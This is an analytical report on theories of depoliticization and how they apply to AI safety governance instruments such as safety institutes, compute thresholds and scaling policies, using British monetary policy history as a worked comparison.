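# Depoliticization and AI safety governance: which instruments remove choices from politics and which move them

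## What is depoliticization, and what kinds are there?

Depoliticization makes a decision less openly political by changing who takes it, how they take it, or whether people still see a choice at all. A government depoliticizes interest rates when it hands them to an independent central bank, and a minister depoliticizes a spending cut by telling voters that world markets leave no alternative. Political scientists, many of them British, developed the idea from about 2000, as Western democracies handed one area of policy after another to unelected experts or fixed rules. They use the word repoliticization for the return of such a decision to open dispute.

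Depoliticization is relevant to AI safety governance, which consists of the laws, public bodies, company commitments and technical tests that governments and developers use to try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which AI models deserve scrutiny and who may hold a model back. Governments and developers now make many of these decisions through AI safety institutes, compute thresholds, scaling policies and evaluations, all of which look technical. It is hard to tell whether these instruments take choices out of politics or only move them elsewhere without first defining what politics is and how a choice can leave it.

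### Politics as contingency and deliberation

The political scientist Hay (2007) defines politics as "the realm of contingency and deliberation", where contingency means that things could turn out differently depending on what people do. This definition covers more than what ministers and parliaments do, so a decision can remain political after it leaves their hands. His book, *Why We Hate Politics*, asks why voters in the rich democracies have grown so cynical about politics, and answers partly that politicians keep giving responsibility away. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* (Toplišek, 2019) quotes Hay's definition, then attacks the model he built on it.

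*Comparing Strategies of (De)Politicisation in Europe*, a survey of the field by Buller, Dönmez and colleagues (2019), breaks Hay's idea of politics into four connected properties. Politics requires a choice, people with the capacity to make it, room for them to discuss the alternatives in public or in private, and a likelihood that their actions will affect other people. Situations that lack all four belong to what Hay calls the realm of necessity, in which "Fate and nature fight it out for supremacy". An earthquake is in that realm, but a building code isn't, because a council could have made it stricter or laxer.

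On this view politics can happen anywhere, including a cabinet room, a newspaper or a family kitchen, and some critics find the definition too broad for that reason. But it usefully lets Hay count the work of a public agency as politics. In an example from the opening chapter of his book, no single corporation can afford to protect the environment unless it is sure that its rivals will do the same, so each goes on polluting and everyone suffers. An environmental agency with real authority can negotiate standards and enforce them on every corporation. Yet Hay also counts the transfer of public functions to independent bodies as depoliticization.

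The two are compatible because the same agency structure can have either effect, depending on who made the decision before. An agency brings a matter into politics when it regulates what firms used to settle for themselves, but moves a decision away from the centre when it takes over from a minister. This matters for AI because companies made many of the decisions before any public body did.

### Three definitions

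Peter Burnham, who writes on British economic policy, gave the field its most quoted definition in 2001. Depoliticization, as Buller and colleagues quote him, places "at one remove the political character of decision-making". State managers, Burnham's term for ministers and senior officials, want to look as though they no longer answer for the outcome while keeping their influence behind the scenes. Burnham therefore refuses to equate depoliticization with devolving or decentralizing power. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, restates the point as a paradox in which state managers may end up with more political control by putting the contested side of governing at a distance.

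Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, in *Depoliticisation: Principles, Tactics and Tools* (2006), kept politicians at the centre but counted more of what they do as depoliticization. They defined it as the tools, mechanisms and institutions through which politicians try to govern indirectly, or try to persuade the public that it can no longer reasonably hold them responsible for an issue. By this definition, a minister who gives up no powers but convinces people that an issue is beyond any government's control has depoliticized it.

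The widest of the three definitions comes from Wood and Flinders (2014), in *Rethinking depoliticisation*. Wood's short companion essay, also titled *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, describes depoliticization as a narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics that constrains choice and agency over matters of public concern. The definition is not limited to politicians, so journalists, interest groups, celebrities and people talking over dinner can all depoliticize an issue or resist others' attempts to do so.

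If newspapers gradually lost interest in prison conditions, Wood and Flinders would count this as depoliticization, but Burnham would not, because no state manager would have done anything. If a minister gave a decision to an agency and really lost all influence over it, Flinders and Buller could easily explain this as a move to indirect government. The case fits Burnham's account badly, because the covert influence he expects is missing.

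Burnham argues that his narrow usage keeps the concept precise. Stretching the word to cover society at large, he says, leads to the "rather bland assertion that depoliticisation is everywhere". Buller and colleagues see the force of this argument but think the narrow usage leaves half the process unexplained. Politicians who prefer to keep their distance from a problem will presumably take responsibility back only when somebody pushes them, and the people who push are mostly outside the state. A theory that covers only ministers can therefore record that a decision has come back to them but explain little about how.

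The word also has an older, broader use. Toplišek traces it to the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand, who in 1962 described ideologies turning into administrative techniques for reaching goals that nobody disputed any more. More recent theorists of "post-politics" similarly describe a condition of whole societies. Chantal Mouffe sees it as the repression of antagonism, Jacques Rancière as the disavowal of inequality, and Slavoj Žižek as the foreclosure of class struggle. Buller and colleagues report the political theorist Jonathan Dean's complaint that such claims often rest on little evidence and circulate among academics as a sort of folk tale. Even if Dean is too harsh, the concept is of little help in comparing policy instruments, such as a safety institute and a reporting threshold, because it describes a condition that pervades the whole society.

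### Principles, tactics and tools

Flinders and Buller split depoliticization into three levels, borrowing from Peter Hall's 1993 distinction between a policy's goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. A principle is the general belief that politicians should stay out of some matter. A tactic is the method they use to do so. A tool is the specific device used to carry out the tactic, such as a central bank's statute or a numerical budget rule. People can agree on one level and disagree on another. For instance, two parties may both want experts to handle drug approvals but disagree about the agency's powers.

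Most of their article deals with the tactics, of which they describe three.

In **institutional depoliticization**, politicians set a broad mandate and leave the day-to-day decisions within it to an appointed body, but keep the power to change the mandate. The standard British example is the Bank of England. In 1997 the Blair government gave it operational control of interest rates, which meant borrowers could blame the Bank rather than the Chancellor when rates rose. The government continued to set the inflation target.

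In **rule-based depoliticization**, politicians still make the decisions but publicly commit to an explicit rule that leaves them little discretion. The reasoning goes back to economists of the 1970s, whose work Wamsley (2025) reviews in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*. They argued that politicians time growth measures to suit elections, and that firms and consumers learn to expect this, so the measures stop producing growth and only cause inflation. A rule that anyone could check was supposed to prevent this. Tony Blair's New Labour government adopted a "golden rule" that it would borrow, over the economic cycle, only to pay for investment. The Chancellor still wrote the budget, and could answer a request for more day-to-day spending by pointing to the rule.

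Rules of this kind may not bind governments very tightly. Governments impose fiscal rules on themselves, and Wamsley notes that British politicians have often broken or adjusted theirs. The rules are still central to budget policy, which suggests that much of their value lies in allowing governments to appeal to discipline.

In **preference-shaping depoliticization**, politicians use ideological or rhetorical claims to persuade people that an issue lies beyond politics. Ministers keep all their formal powers, but the public stops asking them to use those powers. New Labour's talk of globalization is the usual example. Wamsley describes how governments of the "Third Way", the centrist politics of the 1990s, presented integrated financial markets as a constraint to which any economic policy had to conform. Hay has contrasted this with the New Right, which a decade or two earlier argued for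 free markets as a moral cause in a time of crisis. A moral cause invites an opposing one, so it is easier to contest than a dispassionate account of market constraints, even when the two lead to much the same policy.

A single instrument can easily combine these tactics. A central bank with an inflation target has an appointed committee and a published rule, and its defenders usually argue that elected politicians cannot be trusted with interest rates. Classifying each instrument under only one tactic can therefore miss others it uses.

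The three tactics roughly match the three forms of power that the political theorist Steven Lukes set out in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). One person may have power over another by prevailing in an open decision, by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, or by shaping what the other wants. Changing which body decides affects who prevails. A rule keeps certain options off the agenda because everyone knows in advance that they would break it. Preference-shaping closely matches Lukes's third and deepest form of power. The other two tactics fit more loosely, since a delegated agency can also keep a subject off a parliament's agenda, as it does whenever ministers reply that the matter is for the regulator.

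There are four further candidates besides these three tactics. Constitutional depoliticization writes a matter into a constitution, or into some other law that an ordinary majority cannot change. Judicial depoliticization leaves it to the courts. Depoliticization by convention rests only on an understanding among politicians not to fight over a subject, as when parties allow their members a free vote on a question of conscience. Scientization recasts a question of value as one for scientific expertise, so that people who disagree about how much harm to accept seem to need better data. It overlaps heavily with preference-shaping and is an obvious candidate where a technology is involved.

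Besides delegation and rules, Burnham listed efforts to make policy more transparent and to have outsiders validate it. This technique does not clearly fit any of the three tactics. Buller and colleagues suggest the Office for Budget Responsibility as an example, a British body that produces the official economic forecasts on which the budget is based. It decides nothing about taxes or spending, but a Chancellor who ignores its figures loses credibility. An adviser with such standing changes the politics of a decision without taking over the decision itself. Several AI bodies are closer to this model than to a central bank.

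### Hay's ladder and the three forms

The second typology classifies issues by the sphere they belong to. Hay distinguishes a governmental sphere, a public sphere outside government and a private sphere, with a realm of necessity below all three. Issues can move between them. When people began to question religious authority, matters that had looked like fate became things individuals could decide, and so moved from the realm of necessity into the private sphere. Social movements bring private troubles into public debate through consciousness-raising. A lobbying campaign that ends in legislation then moves an issue into the governmental sphere, and one of Hay's examples is the physical punishment of children.

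Depoliticization runs the same course downwards. Wood and Flinders took Hay's three downward steps and derived one form of depoliticization from each.

| Step down | Example | Form in Wood and Flinders |
|---|---|---|
| From government to the public sphere | Ministers pass public functions to independent bodies or to the market | Governmental |
| From the public to the private sphere | People come to see obesity as a matter for the individual, with no part for business or government | Societal |
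| From the private sphere to necessity | A government presents an unwelcome measure as something that globalization forces on it | Discursive |

Governmental depoliticization is close to what Burnham had in mind, and Wood and Flinders treat it fairly briefly because the literature had already covered it well. Even an independent agency that gets its whole budget from the state can fall outside the governmental sphere in Hay's sense, because no elected politician makes its day-to-day decisions.

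Societal depoliticization needs no formal act. Wood describes it as a loss of salience, in which the people who used to discuss an issue in public discuss it less and full deliberation about it stops. This can happen through deliberate silence, through boredom, or when an issue becomes a question of personal conduct. Hay, for example, describes how environmental damage is treated as something for shoppers to put right through what they buy.

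Discursive depoliticization concerns what people take to be possible. Wood's examples show that people can discuss a subject at length while considering very few options. Immigration may dominate the news, but it is depoliticized in this sense if the only policy anyone discusses is to limit it as far as possible. So is climate change if people debate it vigorously but nobody suggests that human beings could do anything about it. The ladder puts this form on the lowest step, but Wood and Flinders accept that it cuts across the others and can occur at any level, in a parliament as readily as in an everyday conversation, and Hay agrees.

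The three forms can also be used to name the places where depoliticization happens. The governmental arena is the state's own decision-making, the societal arena is public debate, and the discursive arena is the language that marks what is open to choice.

### How the two typologies cross

Flinders and Buller classify depoliticization by the methods politicians use, while Wood and Flinders classify it by the arena where it happens and allow for any actor. The two sets of categories only partly correspond.

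Both schemes include delegation to an agency, as the institutional tactic in one and the governmental form in the other. Both also cover language. Preference-shaping is discursive depoliticization done deliberately by a politician, but the discursive form also includes cases where a columnist calls austerity natural, or a scientist describes a technology as unstoppable, without meaning to shield a minister from blame.

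The rule-based tactic has no step of its own on the ladder. A Chancellor who follows a fiscal rule still makes decisions in the governmental sphere, but has less freedom of choice, or appears to. If everyone treats the rule as unchangeable, one could say that part of the budget has moved into the realm of necessity, though that stretches Hay's terms. Societal depoliticization also has no matching tactic, because an issue can fade from public debate without anyone intending it.

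Wood insists that a decision can be at arm's length from ministers and still be the subject of fierce public argument. He gives fertility treatment and prostitution as examples, and observes that this is often true of policies with a strong moral side. In Britain, a specialist authority licenses fertility clinics, but people have kept arguing about embryos and parenthood. Such an issue is depoliticized in the governmental arena and politicized in the societal one. Wood raises the possibility that the two conditions reinforce each other, but leaves this as a question for research.

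So we can conclude less than it seems from the fact that a government has delegated something. We have to examine each arena separately, because an instrument can have quite different effects in each.

### Criticisms of the typologies

Toplišek objects that Hay's ladder tracks an issue from one level to another but leaves out the ideology and power relations that make it move. Hay discusses neoliberalism and public choice theory, which treats politicians and officials as self-interested actors, but in Toplišek's reading he places the effects of both in the perceptions of voters, journalists and politicians, and so never explains why depoliticization arises. Toplišek looks for the explanation in liberalism itself. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, he argues that liberal government came to judge its own conduct by the standard of the market, which gives it a permanent motive to restrain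 politics. On this account, the state intervenes constantly, rather than shrinking, so that the market can appear to run itself. Toplišek would also replace the ladder with a cycle in which depoliticization and repoliticization keep producing each other.

Part of this criticism goes too far. Two of the five chapters of *Why We Hate Politics* deal with the domestic and global sources of depoliticization, so Hay almost certainly addresses its causes. Hay and Toplišek disagree about what kind of cause is an adequate explanation. Hay points to ideas that people came to hold, while Toplišek wants to know what made those ideas so easy to accept.

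Wamsley partly sides with Toplišek, agreeing that accounts in Hay's tradition struggle to explain why some ideas win and others lose. Wamsley also criticizes Burnham, whose work draws on a Marxist theory in which the state must always keep politics and economics apart. If every capitalist state depoliticizes all the time, the theory cannot identify a particular act of depoliticization or explain why policy sometimes becomes openly contentious again. The more an account relies on structure, the harder it seems to be to see single decisions. That is a reason to keep Hay's ladder for comparing policy instruments, although it can show only that a decision has moved, not who gained from the move.

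Wood and Flinders's three forms drew criticism in the same journal issue that introduced them. In *Depoliticisation, Governance and Political Participation*, Fawcett and Marsh (2014) accept that research on depoliticization had advanced faster than its concepts, but they doubt that classifying its forms is the best remedy. They also put the word "evidence" in inverted commas when referring to evidence for depoliticization. Fawcett and Marsh recommend an approach through metagovernance, the steering of the networks, markets and agencies that do the governing. They argue that this approach can account for a rise in depoliticization and a simultaneous process of repoliticization, whereas a list of downward steps draws attention to only one of them.

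The point about steering is a good one, and it fits Burnham's suspicion that ministers who delegate have not really given up control. It is an objection to careless use of the typology more than to the typology itself. Anyone who records that a decision has moved to an agency should also record who appoints the agency's head, who sets its budget and who can change its task.

Hay (2014) replies to the whole collection in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, defending the earlier writers, whom Wood and Flinders had called a "first wave" in need of correction by a second. He argues that the older theory could already describe the interplay of depoliticizing and repoliticizing tendencies, and that the new case studies succeed by drawing on it. He would call them a "second generation". He has a fair case, since the three forms come from his own ladder. Wood and Flinders added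 attention to people outside government, and they rest their argument on that addition, charging that earlier research had viewed the subject too narrowly.

### Four instruments of AI safety governance

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "AI safety institute" remains a handy label for all such bodies.

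A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. Training is the process that produces a model, and lawmakers measure the computation it uses in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

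A scaling policy, or frontier safety framework, is a developer's published commitment to apply stated safeguards when its models reach stated capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each developer writes its own policy and can revise it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to inform a decision. Testers might check whether a model can break into a protected computer network, or how much it would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Developers, safety institutes and outside firms run these tests. A scaling policy depends on them because only a test can show that a model has reached the capability level that triggers the policy's safeguards.

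Very little published work applies the two typologies to AI safety governance. Some writers have called the language of AI safety depoliticizing, but that concerns only the discursive arena. No study appears to have applied either typology in full to the four instruments. When Buller and colleagues listed the fields in which scholars had used the concept, they included economic, health, energy, environmental and immigration policy, international development and urban politics, but not AI. Classifying a safety institute or a compute threshold in these categories is therefore this report's own extension of the political scientists' work.

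A safety institute at least resembles the bodies that Flinders and Buller had in mind, and a compute threshold is plainly a rule. Scaling policies are harder to classify. The first typology covers tactics used by politicians, but companies write scaling policies. Burnham's definition would exclude these policies unless a government had deliberately left the decision to the company. They do fit Hay's spheres, since a company's own decision about risk starts in the private sphere, and publishing that decision may move it into the public sphere.

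## How can a choice that has been removed be told from one that has been moved?

Flinders and Buller concede in their 2006 article that "depoliticization" is somewhat of a misnomer. When ministers hand a decision to an agency, somebody still has to weigh the same interests against each other, so the politics remains and only the arena or the procedure changes. They suggest that "arena-shifting" may be the better name. Wamsley adopts the term and adds that politics shifts to places further from elections and popular argument.

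Taken literally, the concession means that nobody ever takes a choice out of politics, because parliament can repeal the statute behind any agency, a government can break its own rule, and voters can stop believing what ministers tell them about globalization. If such possibilities are enough to keep a choice open, the idea doesn't help us compare a safety institute with a compute threshold, because every choice is open.

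### Removal as a matter of degree

In this report, a choice counts as removed when no working procedure remains by which the people it binds, or their representatives, can reopen it. If such a procedure survives but different people now decide in a different place, the choice has only moved. This test is separate from whether the decision involves conflicting values. A central bank that raises interest rates favours savers over borrowers, however it got that power, so the decision stays political in Flinders and Buller's sense whether or not the borrowers have a way to reopen it.

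Removal in this sense comes in degrees, because some procedures are much harder to use than others. An ordinary majority can repeal a British statute, sometimes within a day. Amending the treaties of the European Union requires every member state to agree. The extreme case is a choice that no later decision can undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. A parliament could punish the developer or forbid further releases, but it couldn't undo that release.

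Legal obstacles are only part of what makes a choice hard to contest. In *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, Toplišek describes how, when a network of private contractors takes over a state service, people who want to defend the service no longer know whom to address, who is responsible or which channel to use. They are still legally free to object, but the confusion may stop most of them.

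A scale like this has no natural cut-off, so deciding when a procedure is too difficult to count as a working one is partly a matter of judgement. I think this drawback is acceptable, because the alternative is to put an interest rate decision and an irreversible release in the same category.

### Five questions

The following test is this report's own. It borrows the political scientists' distinctions, but none of them proposed it.

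1. What exactly is the choice?
2. Who makes it now?
3. Who can reopen it, by what procedure and at what cost?
4. Do the people who make it disclose the value judgement in it?
5. Do the people it affects have standing to object?

The choice has to be described narrowly enough that one can find out who made the same choice before the instrument existed. "Monetary policy" and "AI safety" are too broad, because each covers dozens of decisions that different people make. "How much help with a cyberattack may a model give before its developer must hold it back?" has about the right scope.

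The answer to the second question should name whoever settles the matter, even if someone else signs. On the third question, a procedure works only if people who wanted to use it would know about it and could use it in time for the result to matter. Using it can lose votes, money, time or reputation, and can disrupt other things.

The fourth question is there because people cannot easily dispute a judgement they cannot see. Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but whether that likelihood is acceptable depends on how one weighs the model's benefits against the harm. A published pass mark can settle that judgement without anyone having argued for it.

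In the fifth question, standing means a recognized right to have an objection heard. Lawyers use the word for the right to bring a case to court, but a vote, a formal consultation or a parliamentary committee hearing can also provide standing.

Anyone using the test has to answer questions two to five twice, once for the period before the instrument was introduced and once for the period after. Only the third question determines whether the choice has been removed. If a working procedure survives, the user compares how easy it is to use, how much the decision-makers disclose and who can object in each period. The results can be mixed, as when a body publishes all its reasoning but voters cannot dismiss it.

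### The baseline, and four possible outcomes

Most classic studies of depoliticization begin with a minister who gives up a power, or seems to, and the researcher follows that power downwards. This is presumably why arena-shifting sounds like a move away from democracy.

Before governments took much interest in AI, companies decided what to build, how to test it and when to release it, and the public usually learned of these decisions afterwards, if at all. On Hay's ladder such choices start in the private sphere, so an instrument can move them up as well as down. For instance, giving an unelected official the right to inspect a company's test results takes nothing away from ministers if they never had that right.

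This report's baseline is where the choice was actually made before the instrument existed. A critic could reasonably prefer to compare the instrument with what might have happened without it. For example, a government might set up a weak testing body and thereby relieve the pressure on parliament to pass a strong law. The body improves on the company's secrecy but falls short of the law that might have been passed. That complaint is legitimate and deserves a separate entry, but the hypothetical law makes a poor baseline because people can imagine whatever law they like, and any instrument will look depoliticizing next to a sufficiently democratic alternative.

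Some choices have no obvious predecessor. Nobody decided how much training computation should trigger legal duties until lawmakers thought of using computation that way. In such cases, it helps to ask what the new choice governs. If it governs how much outside scrutiny a model receives, developers were already making that choice, generally by allowing very little.

Once the baseline is clear, there are four possible outcomes. The choice may have been removed, in the sense already given. It may have moved somewhere less open, where those affected find it harder to see, dispute or reverse, or somewhere more open. Or it may be unchanged, because the same people decide it on the same terms as before, as when a ministry only renames its testing team.

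### British monetary policy

Over many years, British governments have tried several ways of distancing politicians from decisions about interest rates, and we know how most of these arrangements ended.

Britain returned to the gold standard in 1925, after a break that began with the First World War. The law fixed the value of the pound in gold. The Bank of England, then privately owned, set interest rates, but it was expected to raise them when gold drained abroad, whatever this did to employment. The economist John Maynard Keynes attacked the return to gold, but the leaders of both main parties accepted it, and its defenders described it as a system that ran itself. An ordinary Act of Parliament was enough to end it, and Parliament suspended it in a single day in September 1931. According to an old story, a former Labour minister complained that nobody had told his colleagues they could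 do that. I would place the gold standard nearer to removal than any of the later British arrangements, because hardly anyone in power thought of using this procedure during the six years it was available.

Under the monetary targets of the 1980s, by contrast, ministers still chose interest rates. Margaret Thatcher's government published targets for the growth of the money supply and presented high interest rates as the means of meeting them. But ministers also set the targets, and when the money supply grew too fast they revised the targets and eventually dropped them. The targets gave ministers a less personal way to explain the rates they chose.

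In October 1990 Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept European currencies within agreed bands against one another. The Chancellor still announced British interest rates, but had to keep them high enough to hold the pound in its band against the German mark. Much of the decision had therefore moved to Germany's central bank, which set its rates for German conditions and did not have to hear from British borrowers. Labour also supported membership, so voters who disliked the policy had no large party to turn to. Ministers needed the other members' agreement to change the pound's central rate, but they could suspend membership on their own. They did so in September 1992, after spending billions of pounds of reserves in a failed attempt to defend the pound. For almost two years British voters had less influence over the choice, and getting it back badly damaged the Conservatives'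 reputation for economic competence.

The government then took a more direct role. *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025), a history by two members of the Bank's staff, describes how the Chancellor set a target range for inflation of 1 to 4 per cent and decided interest rates after regular meetings with the Governor of the Bank. In the months before the May 1997 election, Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor, repeatedly rejected the Governor's advice to raise rates.

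### The Bank of England after 1997

Gordon Brown, Clarke's Labour successor, announced within days of the election that the Bank would set interest rates. The manifesto had promised to free monetary policy from "short-term political manipulation", but independence for the Bank had played no part in the campaign. Brown's adviser Ed Balls later explained that the Bank had been calling for higher rates, and Labour feared that opponents would tell voters a Labour government would mean higher rates. So the decision to delegate was hardly contested at the polls, though Parliament debated it before passing the *Bank of England Act 1998*.

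The first question of the test separates monetary policy into at least three choices. Under this reform, they went to three different places, though people usually describe the reform as taking monetary policy out of politics.

| Choice | Who made it before May 1997 | Who makes it under the Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether stable prices come before growth and jobs | The Chancellor, with no statutory guidance | Parliament, which put stable prices first | Moved somewhere more open |
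| What rate of inflation to aim for | The Chancellor | The Chancellor, at least once a year | Largely unchanged |
| What interest rate to set | The Chancellor, on the Bank's advice | A committee of nine at the Bank | Moved somewhere less open |

The first row may look surprising, but no statute defined the Bank's objectives from 1946, when the state took it into public ownership, until 1998. The 1998 Act states them in two lines that anyone can read and any member of Parliament can propose to amend. Brown himself called in 2020 for the Bank to take unemployment as seriously as inflation, and in 2022 candidates for the Conservative leadership suggested making the mandate tougher on inflation. Such arguments have succeeded in New Zealand, where a Labour government put employment on a par with stable prices in 2019 and a new government reversed this in 2023. Ministers now have less flexibility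 over the ranking, because amending an Act takes longer than changing a Chancellor's decision, but everyone else can dispute it more easily.

The Act made the setting of the inflation target somewhat more public. The Treasury must publish the target and lay a copy before Parliament, but Parliament does not vote on it. Salib and Ghazaleh mention calls for more parliamentary oversight of this step. They also regard the yearly letter as a source of democratic legitimacy, and governments have used it to add energy security, climate change and other concerns to the Bank's secondary objective.

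Only the choice of interest rate went to the experts. The Bank must publish the committee's decisions and minutes that record how members voted. When inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor. Disclosure probably improved, because a Chancellor who held rates down before an election had no reason to reveal the motive. But voters can no longer punish the person who sets the rate.

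Ministers can still override the committee, but the *Bank of England Act 1998* makes this difficult. The Treasury must first consult the Governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require a direction. It must then make an order and lay it before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even if they do. While it is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives are suspended. No government has used this power, which was still in the text of the Act current in May 2025.

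The courts offer those affected very little. Salib and Ghazaleh explain that a claimant normally has to show that the decision affects them directly and adversely. An interest rate affects almost everyone with a mortgage or savings, so it is hard for any one of them to claim a special interest. Even a claimant who met this test could challenge how the committee reached its decision, but generally not whether the decision was wise. People exposed to the risks of a widely used AI model could face a similar difficulty, because there are many of them and the harm to any one is uncertain.

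### Two hard cases

The transfer of powers to the European Union is one of two cases in Flinders and Buller's article that are harder for the test to classify. It looks like depoliticization because a national parliament loses a decision. But the decision often goes to ministers from the member states and elected members of the European Parliament, and it is odd to call a choice depoliticized when hundreds of politicians vote on it.

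Much depends on whom one counts as "those bound by the choice". European voters together can still reopen the choice, at least in principle, but voters in a single country can no longer do so by changing their own government, because other countries may outvote it. Most transfers therefore count as moves, usually to somewhere less open to any one national electorate. If companies used to decide the matter for themselves, however, the transfer may make it more open to those voters.

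Monetary policy in the euro area is an exception that comes close to being removed from politics. The European Central Bank decides what price stability means. No executive body can override it, and the treaties forbid it to take instructions from any government. Every member state would have to agree to change those provisions. A country can still leave the Union, as Britain did after its 2016 referendum, but leaving also reopens thousands of other choices.

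The other hard case is preference-shaping that leads the public to believe its government is powerless when it isn't. Suppose ministers could tax companies more heavily, but voters have become convinced that the companies would all move abroad. Ministers formally have the same choice as before, but nobody presses them to raise the tax. Hay attributes part of the public's disenchantment with politics to this kind of belief that governments are losing the capacity to act.

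The procedure has to work, and it doesn't work for people who do not know they have it. So I would count this as partial removal, but of an unusually shallow kind, because nobody has to repeal a law to end it. Once enough people learn that the government can act, the choice is open again, much as people learned in 1931 that the gold standard was optional.

This answer creates a difficulty, because people also leave a procedure unused when they are content with the results. An analyst can check whether anyone with a following proposes to use it. The arguments over the Bank of England's mandate suggest that people know Parliament can change it. The analyst also needs independent evidence that the government could act. Without it, an analyst who calls the public mistaken is only substituting their own view of what is possible for the public's.

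### What the test cannot detect

The test relies mostly on formal powers and published procedures, so it can miss informal influence. This makes it hard to confirm or refute Burnham's suspicion that ministers gain control by appearing to give it up. The Chancellor appoints four of the nine members of the Bank of England's committee. The Bank explained when the Act was new that a Treasury observer may also attend the committee's meetings and speak, but not vote. Recording these facts under the second question doesn't show how much weight the others present give to what the observer says.

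Unused powers are just as hard to assess. From 1946 the Treasury could direct the Bank in the public interest, but it never did. Salib and Ghazaleh quote the historian Harold James, who likens this power to a nuclear deterrent too terrifying to deploy. Officials at the Bank believed that the Governor would have to resign if the Treasury ever issued a direction. James adds that the Bank occasionally used the power against the government by daring the Treasury to issue one. The unused clause seems to have given both sides some leverage, which a count of directions issued would not show.

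Deciding what an independent body may examine can matter more than controlling what it concludes. Wood gave an example in 2017, after the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats. The government set up a public inquiry at arm's length from ministers, but also set its terms, which in Wood's account largely ruled out examining how the state funds social housing. If one describes the choice as "what caused the fire?", the inquiry looks independent. The test reveals the government's part only if one also asks who decided what the inquiry could consider.

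The test examines one choice at a time, so it can also miss a wider pattern. *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation*, a 2013 conference paper, describes how the Blair government devolved the running of public services while the Prime Minister's office and the Treasury increased their control over strategy. The paper recommends studying how the mix of instruments changes over time instead of looking for a single large shift from politicized to depoliticized government. A minister who gives up one decision may be taking control of another, so the test result for the first should not be taken to cover both.

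Open disagreement is some of the best evidence of who decides. Clarke's refusals before the 1997 election clearly show that the Chancellor held the power over interest rates. If he and the Governor had always agreed, an outsider would have found it much harder to tell which of them was deferring to the other.

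## Do AI safety institutes take decisions out of politicians' hands?

The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States take almost no decisions out of politicians' hands, because politicians never gave them any to make. Both institutes test AI models that developers choose to share, and report what they find. The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but it works for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can fine a developer or restrict access to its model.

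### Three bodies compared

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the British institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a government taskforce chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak and his Technology Secretary had picked. Parliament passed no Act to create it. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers can change its leaders and tasks.

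Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute at the same time. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about his months on its staff, the political philosopher Reich (2025) recalls that Congress never authorized or funded the institute. The Commerce Department paid for it with what he calls "couch change" from its own budget, and Stanford University lent him to the government for free. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House.

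The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 as one of its own departments. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act later that year. The Act puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on. The AI Office does this work on the Commission's behalf.

The institutes' budgets differ widely. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 in The Indian Express, reports that the British institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. The American body gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, so the £360 million must cover several years (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026 in La Nación). In October the British government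 promised another £120 million (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times). The unit in Brussels that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the Commission's powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

| December 2026 | British institute | American institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; part of a ministry | No statute; part of the Commerce Department | A Commission department that enforces the AI Act |
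| Who picks its head | The ministry | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
| What it may demand of developers | Nothing | Nothing | Information, documents and access to models |
| What it may forbid | Nothing | Nothing | The Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### Testing without a delegated decision

Institutional depoliticization, the obvious label for all three bodies, applies only where somebody has delegated a decision, as with the Bank of England. British testers who get a model to explain how to make anthrax can tell its developer and the government, but they cannot delay the model's release.

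Reich recalls that he and his American colleagues always took care to deny being a "safety certification agency". They ran a narrow range of tests, mainly of whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the results gave no information about ordinary uses of AI. He worried about people mistaking the tests for certification because developers stood to gain from the mistake. A company whose model had gone through government tests could claim that it wasn't grading its own work, and could cite the tests in its defense if a disaster led to lawsuits. If the public took testing for official approval, people might stop asking who had decided that the model was safe enough. That would be discursive depoliticization, and it could happen even though nobody had delegated any decisions.

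The British institute can't decide which models it tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from frontier models for a time in 2026. Testing had resumed by October, when it included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The resumption followed work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). British ministers had no legal power to restore access themselves.

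In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters he would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation came to seem the better method, according to a summary in ITPro's *Reports*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, responded in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The only legislation he discussed changing was a cyber security bill already before Parliament, and those changes dealt more with incidents than with releases.

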